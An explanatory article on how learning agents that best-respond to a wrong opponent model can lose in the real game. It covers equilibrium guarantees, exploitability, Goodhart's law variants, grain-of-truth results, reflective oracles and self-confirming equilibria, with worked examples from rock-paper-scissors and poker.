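# Learning agents and wrong opponent models: when equilibrium play is optimal against an estimate and harmful in the real game

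## Background: games, best responses and exploitability

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people or programs decide. A *game* has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Poker, auctions, and two shops setting prices for the same goods are all examples.

If a player knew exactly how the others would act, choosing a strategy would be an ordinary optimisation problem. Players almost never know this, so a player that learns from experience works from an estimate of what the others will do. Researchers call this estimate an *opponent model*, even when the others are partners; Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the name to early work on competitive games such as chess. The estimate can be wrong, and learning may still converge on a strategy that is the best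 response to the estimated opponents but loses to the real ones.

### A worked example

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the problem. Two players choose at the same moment. The loser pays the winner 1, and neither pays if they tie. A player can always choose the same action or use a *mixed strategy*, which gives each action a probability. The *expected payoff* is the average payoff over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

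Suppose a player has watched an opponent and estimates that the opponent plays rock with probability 0.40, paper with 0.30 and scissors with 0.30. Against that opponent, paper wins 40% of the time and loses 30% of the time, so it earns 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 a round. Rock earns nothing on average and scissors loses 0.10. Paper is therefore the *best response*, the strategy that earns most against a given opponent strategy. Mixing in some rock or scissors would lower the average, so the player should choose paper every round, even if the opponent favours rock by only a few percentage points.

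If the estimate is wrong and the opponent really plays rock 0.30, paper 0.30 and scissors 0.40, constant paper loses 0.10 a round on average, while the best response, constant rock, would gain 0.10. Worse, an opponent who notices this can switch to constant scissors and win every round. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it hard. A player who ignores the estimate and plays each action with probability one third has an expected payoff of zero against any opponent.

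| Strategy | Against the model (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | Against the truth (0.30, 0.30, 0.40) | Against the worst opponent for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +0.10 | −1 |
| Always paper | +0.10 | −0.10 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.10 | 0 | −1 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why equilibrium play is safe in a two-player zero-sum game

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each action with probability one third.

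The game is also *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. In two-player zero-sum games, unlike in most games, a player using an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose in expectation, whatever the opponent does. This holds as long as the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in each seat (Brown and Sandholm, 2019).

The proof is short, and each step shows what the guarantee depends on. Let $u(x, y)$ be the first player's expected payoff when that player uses strategy $x$ and the opponent uses $y$. The opponent receives $-u(x, y)$. Let $(x^*, y^*)$ be an equilibrium, and let $v = u(x^*, y^*)$.

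Since $y^*$ is a best response to $x^*$, it already pushes the first player's payoff as low as any strategy can push it against $x^*$. Any other $y$ therefore leaves the first player with $v$ or more. The same reasoning from the other side shows that nobody can guarantee more than $v$: $x^*$ is a best response to $y^*$, so an opponent who plays $y^*$ holds every strategy to $v$ or less. Together,

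$$\max_x \min_y u(x, y) = \min_y \max_x u(x, y) = v.$$

The number $v$ is the *value of the game*. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0.

A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but they all have the same value. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that they are also interchangeable, meaning that one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. So a player doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the opponent has worked out, and needs no opponent model.

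Equilibrium play is safe, but it can win less than a strategy that exploits the opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move one third of the time only ties on average with an opponent who always plays rock. The difference is usually smaller in more complex games, where, as Brown and Sandholm point out, opponents make mistakes that lose to equilibrium play even though it doesn't target them. All the superhuman programs they list for two-player zero-sum games, from checkers to Go and two-player poker, came from approximating an equilibrium rather than looking for weaknesses in the opponent.

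Poker adds hidden cards. A player who holds a king and faces a bet may be in any of several positions, depending on what the opponent holds, and must act the same way in all of them. A group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart is an *information set*, and a strategy for poker gives a probability to each action at each information set. Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with a six-card deck that researchers use because they can solve it exactly, has 936 information sets, according to Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bets have fixed sizes, has roughly 9.17 × 10<sup>17</sup> game states, according to Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. The proof above still holds, with $x$ and $y$ now standing for complete plans. Estimating an opponent becomes harder, however, because play reaches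 many information sets rarely or never.

### Where the guarantee lapses

The proof assumes that there is only one opponent and that the opponent's gain is the player's loss. If either assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds.

Even with two players, equilibrium strategies can fail when the players share interests. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a simple example in which two players each choose a or b, and each receives 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Both choosing a is an equilibrium, as is both choosing b. If one player learned the first equilibrium and the other learned the second, both receive 0, though each is following an equilibrium strategy. The Battle of the Sexes game adds a partial conflict, because a couple want to spend the evening together but one prefers the opera and the other football.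 According to *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018), the wife receives the worst payoff in the game if she follows the opera equilibrium while her husband follows the football one.

With three players, the guarantee fails even when interests are strictly opposed. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a majority-vote game in which each player picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, nobody gains or loses; otherwise the two in the majority receive 1/2 each and the third player loses 1. Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, but a player who follows it loses 1 point each round if both opponents pick 1. Tossing a fair coin reduces the average loss to half a point a round against two opponents who always pick the same number as each other, and no strategy can guarantee a better average.

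These failures have another cause besides a mismatch between equilibria, as a second game from MacQueen and Wright shows. Player 0 can relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack one another, for a stake of β. In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other, the attacks cancel, and everyone gets zero. If player 1 alone switched to attacking player 0, it would win β from player 0 but lose β to player 2, whose attack would no longer be cancelled. If both switch to attacking player 0, each wins β and player 0 loses 2β. A Nash equilibrium rules out profitable changes by one player at a time. That covers everything the opposition can do in a two-player game, but in a three-player game two opponents may still profit by changing together.

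Without the guarantee, a player needs an opponent model. Ge and colleagues prove that a player in a symmetric game with three or more players can be sure of an equal share only if the opponents all use the same strategy, there are limits on how they can adapt, and the player models them. If the opponents are not restricted in these ways, there are games in which no strategy guarantees an equal share.

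Equilibrium-style methods can still work outside the safe class. Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker without any such guarantee. MacQueen and Wright partly explain why. They show that a bounded version of the guarantee holds in games that nearly split into separate two-player games, provided that an equilibrium of the whole game is also close to an equilibrium of each two-player game. Their experiments on Leduc poker suggest that learning in multiplayer poker produces strategies that roughly meet this condition. This evidence is specific to poker, so a designer working on another game would have to show that the condition holds there too.

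### Exploitation and exploitability

Two quantities with confusingly similar names describe how a strategy fares against other players. Both start from the value of the game. *Exploitation* is what a strategy $x$ earns above the value against one particular opponent $y$:

$$g(x, y) = u(x, y) - v.$$

*Exploitability* is what $x$ loses, relative to the value, against the opponent that is worst for it:

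$$e(x) = v - \min_y u(x, y).$$

Exploitation needs a named opponent. Exploitability is a property of the strategy alone, and it is never negative. With $e(y)$ defined the same way for the opponent's strategy, a single line connects them:

$$-e(x) \;\le\; g(x, y) \;\le\; e(y).$$

A player can win no more than the opponent's exploitability and lose no more than its own. In the running example, constant paper has an exploitation of 0.10 against the modelled opponent, which is the maximum because that opponent's exploitability is 0.10. Constant paper has an exploitability of 1, so the player could lose ten times as much per round as it could win against the modelled opponent. Equilibrium play has an exploitability of zero, and a range of hedged strategies has exploitability between zero and 1.

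A modest error in the model does only modest damage if the opponent's strategy stays fixed. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives a bound showing that even a full best response does only slightly worse than expected against an opponent close to the model. But a slight drop can matter when the expected gain is small. In rock-paper-scissors, each hundredth of probability that moves from rock to scissors costs constant paper two hundredths of a point. A shift of 0.05 therefore wipes out the whole expected profit of 0.10 points, and a shift of 0.10 turns it into a loss of the same size. Exploitability measures a different danger, that the opponent moves far from the model, perhaps on purpose.

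Terminology varies between papers. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) calls exploitation "gain", and Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, use "best-response gain" for the most that anyone could win from a given opponent. The definition of exploitability also varies. Caen and colleagues point out that OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games for research, reports the sum of both players' exploitabilities, while *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) takes an average over the players. For the same pair of strategies in a two-player zero-sum game, the sum is twice the average.

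Researchers measure exploitability because results against a fixed set of opponents can be misleading. A program that exploits the quirks of those opponents will score well but, according to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, may be brittle against others.

### Explicit and implicit models, and what it means to converge

An explicit opponent model makes predictions that someone could write down. The oldest method, fictitious play, counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and treats the frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy. In an example from *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023), the opponent has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times, so the estimate is 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. Because the counts ignore order, this method cannot distinguish an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors from one who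 chooses uniformly at random, although anyone who spotted the cycle could win every round. In poker, a model of this type holds a separate set of frequencies for each information set. Albrecht and Stone describe a method by Ganzfried and Sandholm that starts with equilibrium frequencies and shifts them towards the opponent's observed play.

An implicit model makes no such predictions. Its assumption about opponents comes from how the program learned its strategy, especially whom it trained against. In *self-play*, a program trains against copies or past versions of itself, which in effect assumes that future opponents will play much as it does. MacQueen and Wright stress that this is one choice of training partners among others, and that new opponents may behave very differently. Several popular methods for training groups of agents use a central component that observes every agent's actions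 during training. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the agents these methods produce have no explicit means of adapting to an opponent strategy that was absent from training. An implicit model is harder to inspect than an explicit one, so its assumption may go unnoticed until an opponent violates it.

Learning can *converge* in several senses. The strategy itself may stop changing. Play may also keep changing while its long-run average settles. For example, two players using fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors keep switching actions forever, but the frequency of each action approaches one third. In a third sense, learning converges when average *regret* per round falls to zero. Regret is how much more the best single fixed action would have earned, in hindsight, than the learner did.

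The value of convergence depends on the game. Pluribus learned through a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, a self-play method that reduces regret at each decision. Brown and Sandholm explain that in two-player zero-sum games the method's average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium, and so has the equilibrium's guarantee against any opponent. In other games, its average performance still comes to match that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, but only against the opponents the program met in training.

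A learner that keeps updating its estimate can still lose points before it adapts. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors player has based its estimate on 1,000 rounds, in which the opponent played rock 400 times and paper and scissors 300 times each. The opponent then switches to playing only scissors. Paper remains the best response to the running frequencies for another 50 rounds, after which rock is equally good. The player loses 50 points in those rounds, as much as it would have earned in 500 rounds against the modelled opponent.

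## How optimisation turns a modelling error into a loss

A player that best-responds to an opponent model is maximising a proxy. It wants a high $u(x, y)$, the expected payoff from playing strategy $x$ against the opponent's real strategy $y$. It can only calculate $u(x, \hat y)$, the expected payoff against the model $\hat y$, so it chooses the strategy $\hat x$ that maximises $u(x, \hat y)$. Because the model is wrong, $u(x, \hat y)$ is too high for some strategies and too low for others, and maximising it favours the strategies for which it is too high.

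This loss can occur without anyone intending it. In the running example, the opponent only played a fixed mixture, and the learner's own search selected the one action whose payoff its model overestimated. A rival can also exploit the model on purpose by working out which action the learner will choose from it and countering that action, even if the model was perfectly accurate until then. More data protects a learner from the first kind of loss, but does little against a rival who reacts to whatever the learner concludes.

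### Goodhart's law in opponent models

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that now go by his name. They have in mind a regulator who selects by a metric, but all four mechanisms also occur in opponent modelling.

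Sampling noise causes *regressional* Goodhart. If a proxy equals the goal plus noise, selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. Suppose an opponent plays each action in rock-paper-scissors with probability one third, so that every strategy earns zero. After 100 rounds the observed frequencies are bound to be unequal, so some action will look profitable. On average, the best response to those frequencies appears to earn about 0.085 a round. This apparent profit shrinks roughly as 0.85/√n after n rounds, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as much data. Always playing that action still earns zero against this opponent, but it raises the learner's exploitability from 0 to 1.

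*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* proves that a strategy's payoff against a probability distribution over opponent strategies equals its payoff against the mean of that distribution. A learner that starts with an accurate distribution over opponents, updates it and responds to the mean will therefore earn, on average, what it expects, but an accurate starting distribution is hard to obtain.

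*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads into a region where nobody has checked the proxy. For an opponent model, that region consists of positions that play has rarely or never reached. For example, in a small poker game from the same paper, one player holds a king or a jack, with equal chance, and bets either $10 or $1 into a pot of $2. The other player always holds a queen and either calls or folds. A player with a jack wins $1 if the opponent folds. If the opponent calls, the player with the jack loses $11 after the big bet or $2 after the small one.

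Suppose the learner has always bet $1 with its jacks and the opponent has called half the time, for an average loss of $0.50. The learner has never bet $10 with any card, so its model uses a general assumption that opponents fold to big bets 90% of the time. Under that assumption a $10 bluff loses only $0.20 on average, so the learner switches to it. If this opponent really folds 80% of the time, the bluff loses $1.40 on average. The learner will detect the error after some expensive bluffs, but a large game has many unobserved positions, and playing a best response to the model leads the learner to those where the assumption is most favourable to it.

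A model can also be right until the learner acts on it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *causal* Goodhart. In their example, a wind-speed model may be accurate, but building many windmills changes the wind. An opponent who learns can change in the same way, even without a hostile plan. Suppose the opponent uses fictitious play, and the learner has so far played each action equally often. A single round of paper makes scissors the opponent's best response, and the learner then loses every later round if it keeps playing paper.

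In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with different aims makes the proxy unreliable. An opponent might play rock too often until the learner switches to constant paper, then play scissors. Playing extra rock doesn't lower the opponent's expected payoff while the learner is still mixing evenly. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* points out that something similar can happen by accident in poker. A player gets a run of poor cards, looks cautious, notices this reputation and starts to play aggressively. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so it often can't tell a deceiver from an opponent who has simply changed strategy.

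### Failures that need several agents

Manheim extended this scheme to systems with several agents in *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, a draft list of five failures. In *accidental steering*, agents change a system in ways that another agent didn't anticipate. In *coordination failure*, agents with compatible goals interfere with each other. In *adversarial misalignment*, an opponent selects the cases where the victim's model performs worst. *Input spoofing and filtering* means feeding the victim false data or hiding true data. In *goal co-option*, an attacker changes the victim's goal, for instance by tampering with the computer it runs on.

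Accidental steering and coordination failure are the most useful additions, because they can occur without an adversary or a careless learner. In a hypothetical example, three fishing fleets share a lake that can lose 100 tonnes of fish a year without collapsing. Each caught 30 tonnes last year. Each fleet assumes that the other two will catch the same amount again, calculates that it can safely take 40 tonnes, and does so. The total catch is 120 tonnes and the fish stock collapses, which also hurts everyone else who depends on the lake. Each fleet's model fitted last year's data exactly, but each fleet wrongly assumed that the others would keep their catch the same while it optimised its own.

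The other items on the list add less. Adversarial misalignment and spoofing are both forms of adversarial Goodhart, but the distinction matters in practice because checking the data for fakes doesn't protect a designer against an opponent who plays honestly in the positions that the model gets wrong. Goal co-option is mostly a computer security problem. Manheim wanted the list to be exhaustive and free of overlaps but was unsure that it was either, and the fishing example fits under two headings. The list works as a checklist, but it doesn't include estimates of how often each failure happens or how much harm it does.

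### How much a wrong model can cost

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when a proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, how harmful the proxy can become depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors are normally distributed, harder selection weakens the correlation between proxy and goal, but very slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation can turn negative among the top-scoring options, so further optimisation does harm. They warn that in such cases even a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal may be unsafe for selecting anything narrower than the top 14%.

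A best response selects the single top option, which sounds alarming. But in a game with limited stakes the error can't be arbitrarily large, and a little algebra puts a ceiling on the loss to a fixed opponent. Suppose all payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$. Let $d$ be the summed absolute error in the model's action probabilities:

$$d = \sum_j |\hat y(j) - y(j)|.$$

For any strategy $x$, the payoffs against the model and against the real opponent differ by at most $Md$, since each error in a probability multiplies a payoff no larger than $M$. Now let $x^\circ$ be the best response to the real opponent. The learner's shortfall, compared with what a perfect model would have earned, splits into three parts:

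$$u(x^\circ, y) - u(\hat x, y) = [u(x^\circ, y) - u(x^\circ, \hat y)] + [u(x^\circ, \hat y) - u(\hat x, \hat y)] + [u(\hat x, \hat y) - u(\hat x, y)].$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because $\hat x$ is the best response to the model. Each of the other two is at most $Md$. So

$$u(x^\circ, y) - u(\hat x, y) \le 2Md.$$

In the running example, the model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to rock, paper and scissors, while the true probabilities are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The summed error is 0.2 and $M$ is 1, so the bound is 0.4. The actual shortfall is 0.2, because constant rock would have gained 0.10 and constant paper lost 0.10. The three brackets are 0.10, −0.10 and 0.20. The actual shortfall is half the bound because only the last bracket reaches its limit.

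This supports a reasonable objection to worrying about wrong opponent models, which is that small errors cause only small losses and more data makes the errors smaller. After 100 observations of an opponent who plays each action one third of the time, the summed error is typically about 0.11. After 10,000 it is about 0.011, and the bound on the loss is roughly 0.02 a round. A learner that gathers enough observations therefore loses little from errors in its model, provided the opponent never changes and the learner sees every choice.

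Few interesting games have such a favourable bound. In the poker example the summed error was also 0.2, but payoffs ran up to $11, so the bound was $4.40, while the actual shortfall was $0.90 per jack. The learner also had no data on replies to a big bet, so the error there could have been as high as 2, the maximum. No shortfall can exceed $2M$, so the bound is uninformative once $d$ reaches 1.

A more serious problem is that the bound assumes the opponent doesn't change strategy. If the opponent adapts, only the exploitability of the agent's strategy limits the loss, and a more accurate model doesn't reduce that exploitability. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1 even if the model is exactly right.

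How much this matters depends on how likely the opponent is to adapt. Always playing paper gains 0.10 a round if the model is accurate and loses 1 a round if the opponent has adapted to it, so it breaks even when the chance of adaptation is 1 in 11. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* argues that assuming a perfect counter-strategy is too conservative when the learner is fairly confident in its model, and that small departures from the model are a better test. That seems right for a few hands against a stranger, but it is much less convincing for a program that thousands of people can study or that faces other programs trained to beat it.

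### Whether a learner can avoid the error

More data removes sampling noise, but it can't correct a model whose set of possible strategies leaves out the one the opponent is using. It is difficult for a learner to start with a set broad enough to include every opponent it might meet, because the opponent may be a learner too. The set then has to include strategies that depend on predictions about the first learner.

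Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave the classic positive answer in 1993. They studied players who repeat a known game forever, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose optimally given those beliefs. If each player initially assigns some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict one another and eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a *grain of truth*.

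*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how fragile the condition is. In this game, each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed date, or until someone defects, and will defect forever after. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set of strategies they consider, so the guarantee no longer holds.

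Nachbar (2005) proves in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that this problem is widespread. In a large class of repeated games, if players consider a rich enough variety of strategies and can learn to forecast play whenever each uses a strategy that the other considered possible, then neither player considers any of the other's best responses possible. A player who optimises therefore uses a strategy that the other was not prepared to learn.

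In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, suppose that each player believes the other is tossing a coin with some fixed, unknown bias. After any run of play, each player's updated estimate almost always makes one side look better, so each shows that side with certainty. As the estimates move, the players switch sides. Neither player is behaving like a coin with a fixed bias, so both have a misspecified model, even though their initial beliefs covered every possible bias.

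Foster and Young then go further and drop all assumptions about beliefs and learning rules. They replace money in matching pennies with prizes such as ice cream and crisps, so that neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. Technically, they add a small random amount to every payoff before play begins and tell each player only their own payoffs. The argument then has three steps:

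1. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected value, given that player's forecast of the opponent.
2. At any point in the game there are only finitely many forecasts the player could have reached, because the forecast depends on past play and initial beliefs. The chance that randomly drawn payoffs make the two sides exactly equal for one of them is zero. So neither player ever randomises.
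3. If both players choose a side for certain, one of them loses, and would have chosen differently with a correct forecast. In every round, therefore, somebody's forecast is badly wrong.

This version covers players who care only about the current round, and Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead. They count a player as learning to predict if the average squared gap between forecast and actual probabilities falls to zero over time. In the games they construct, at least one player always fails this test, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. In their preprint, Foster and Young say that forecasts fail in "almost every time period". They weaken this to "a positive fraction of the time" in the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, which is still enough to rule out reliable prediction.

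Foster and Young's argument applies only to players who optimise perfectly, so it does not cover a player who randomises between two actions of nearly equal value. Foster and Young also point out that long-run frequencies of play may still approach an equilibrium, as under fictitious play, even though neither player can predict the next move. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies to Nachbar that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible. Under this weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

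### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues instead construct a set of strategies large enough to contain its own best responses. The difficulty is that two programs that predict each other by running each other's code fall into an infinite regress and never finish. Leike and colleagues avoid this by giving every program access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that use the oracle themselves.

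Such an oracle could lead to a contradiction, because a program could query it for the output the program is more likely to produce, and then produce the other one. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. For this program, it gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 0 and 1 equally often and both answers are consistent. The resulting set of strategies contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies of Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the set.

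Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. They also explain why the impossibility theorems don't apply:

- **Nachbar:** One of his conditions requires every randomising strategy in the set to have a deterministic counterpart that only makes moves the randomising one uses reasonably often. The oracle's set includes a strategy that, at step t, predicts program number t and does the opposite. No deterministic program can shadow it at every step.
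- **Foster and Young:** Their proof needs payoffs that can take any real value. The set of games here is only countable, and the oracle has enough freedom to make two actions exactly equal in value.

Prediction between learners is possible in principle, but only under severe conditions. All the players must use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it "hard to see" how anyone could justify this assumption, though they suggest it may be more plausible for members of a common culture. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, but there is no way to compute how close the approximation is. The convergence theorems also put no limit on how long convergence takes, so a player could lose for a very long time first. Even in the limit, they guarantee only approximate equilibria. *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2014) shows that under Kalai and Lehrer's conditions,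 play may remain far from every exact equilibrium.

Accurate prediction also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Leike notes in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that two successful learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may end up defecting forever, since that is also an equilibrium. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do, so two identical copies can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where, under conventional game theory, both would defect and do worse. These agents converge on a best response to their own beliefs, including beliefs about how alike they are.

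Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that an idealised predictor with a reflective oracle can learn a regularity that covers only part of a sequence, such as every second digit repeating the one before it, even if no program could generate the rest. An opponent might similarly be predictable in only some positions. But the result concerns only forecasting, and a player would still have to decide what to do in the other positions.

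All these guarantees are harder to obtain when the players don't know the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues describe two such Bayesian players in matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads, so they win two thirds and one third of the rounds. Either could do better, but each began with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither tries anything else and discovers that the belief is wrong. Leike and colleagues solve this with *Thompson sampling*, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts on it for a while and then draws again. The extra experimentation is enough for play to approach an equilibrium, but the players still generally fail to learn what the others would do in situations that never arise.

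## Wrong beliefs that play never tests

The two players in Leike and colleagues' matching-pennies example never tested the false beliefs that kept them to their routines. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines this kind of stable outcome in general terms. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about every position that play reaches. Beliefs about positions that play never reaches, called *off-path* beliefs, can be wrong in any way. Pierpaolo Battigalli had already defined an equivalent concept for two-player games, *conjectural equilibrium*, in a 1987 undergraduate dissertation.

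Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, state the definition for games in which everyone sees all earlier moves. Let $\sigma$ be the strategies that the players use, and $\sigma_{-i}$ the strategies of everyone except player $i$. Then $\sigma$ is a self-confirming equilibrium if, for each player $i$ and each plan $s_i$ that player $i$ uses with positive probability, there is a belief $\mu_i$ about the other players such that:

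1. no other plan earns more than $s_i$ if $\mu_i$ is true;
2. $\mu_i$ gives the correct probabilities for the others' actions at every position that play reaches when player $i$ follows $s_i$ and the others follow $\sigma_{-i}$.

A Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs at every position, including those that play never reaches. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore self-confirming, but the converse does not hold.

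### A retaliation that never comes

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the firm enters, the incumbent can share the market or start a price war.

| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 4 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1 | 0 |

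The incumbent would share if the entrant entered, because sharing pays it 2 and fighting pays it 0. But the entrant believes that the incumbent would fight with probability 0.9. It expects entry to earn 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7, so it stays out and earns 0, just as it expected. After a thousand rounds it still has no data on how the incumbent responds to entry, and it has missed 2,000 points.

Staying out is not a best response to an incumbent who would share, so these strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. The same actions also occur in a Nash equilibrium where the incumbent would fight, because planning to fight does not lower the incumbent's payoff as long as nobody enters. An observer who sees only the two firms' actions therefore cannot tell whether the entrant is being prudent or making a mistake.

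Fudenberg and Levine compare this trap with the error behind the *Lucas critique*, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. In their example, a peasant can eat some seed corn, worth 1, or plant it and grow 4. A ruler takes 1 in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, and war breaks out half the time. The peasant plants, expecting to keep 1.5 on average. An econometrician notices that high taxes raise 4 and low taxes only 1, and advises the ruler to set high taxes permanently. The peasant then eats the seed, and revenue falls to zero.

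The econometrician's belief was also false and off-path, but acting on it produced the evidence against it, whereas the entrant's belief prevents the action that would test it. In general, agents tend to discover their mistake when a false belief makes a bad option look good, because they try the option, but a false belief that makes a good option look bad can last forever.

Fudenberg and Levine also give an example of a government caught in the second kind of error. The government values low unemployment at 2 and low inflation at 1. Unemployment will be low whatever it does, but it believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment. It therefore keeps inflation high and earns 2, thinking that low inflation would earn it 1, when the real figure is 3. (Fudenberg and Levine put the government's actual payoff at 1, but their own numbers add up to 2.)

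Laboratory experiments suggest that such mistakes are expensive. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. Responders know how much they give up by rejecting an offer, but proposers can't know whether a different offer would have earned them more. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers unknowingly lost three to five times as much as responders knowingly gave up. In the centipede game, where players take turns choosing whether to stop or let a shared prize grow, players who stopped too early lost seven times as much as players who gave money away at the end. Subjects in such experiments usually play only about ten rounds, though, so some of these losses might disappear with practice.

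### Outcomes that no Nash equilibrium produces

With three players, a self-confirming equilibrium can have an outcome that is impossible in any Nash equilibrium. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, discuss a game where this happens, which Fudenberg and David Kreps devised. In a version with simple payoffs, Ann and Bob have a deal. Ann chooses whether to keep or break it, and if she keeps it, Bob faces the same choice. If both keep it, each receives 1. If either breaks it, an arbitrator who can't tell who broke it awards 3 to one of them and nothing to the other. The arbitrator earns the same either way.

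Ann and Bob each believe that the arbitrator would favour the other. Neither expects to gain from breaking the deal, so both keep it and never find out which of them is wrong.

In a Nash equilibrium, Ann and Bob would both know the true probability $r$ that the arbitrator favours Ann. Ann keeps the deal only if $3r \le 1$, and Bob only if $3(1-r) \le 1$. So $r$ would have to be at most 1/3 and at least 2/3, which is impossible.

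The example depends on the arbitrator not knowing who broke the deal. An arbitrator who could see this could favour Bob if Ann broke it and Ann if Bob broke it. Both beliefs could then be true, and keeping the deal would be a Nash outcome. Such a game has *observed deviators*. Fudenberg and Levine's original paper derived its result for these games from a more general theorem. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved that theorem with a counterexample and proved a replacement, under which the result for observed deviators still holds.

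Outcomes can also differ from Nash outcomes when many players take turns in the same role. Suppose that half of a large population of entrants expect the price war and stay out, while the other half have tried entering and learned that the incumbent shares the market. This split can last if players see only their own games. No Nash equilibrium produces it, because rational entrants would split this way only if entering and staying out were equally good, and entering is better against an incumbent who shares.

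The two concepts agree on outcomes under the following conditions:

- **Two players:** each role has a single player with a single set of beliefs, and both know the probabilities of any chance events, such as the deal of the cards.
- **More players:** the game has observed deviators, each role again has a single set of beliefs, and each player believes that the others choose independently.
- **Simultaneous moves:** everyone sees all the actions and chance events after each round. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to play Bayesian games*, show that the self-confirming equilibria are then exactly the Nash equilibria with shared beliefs about chance.

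Rock-paper-scissors meets the last condition, so a false belief can't go undetected in this way. In poker it can, because players never see what an opponent would have done in positions that didn't arise.

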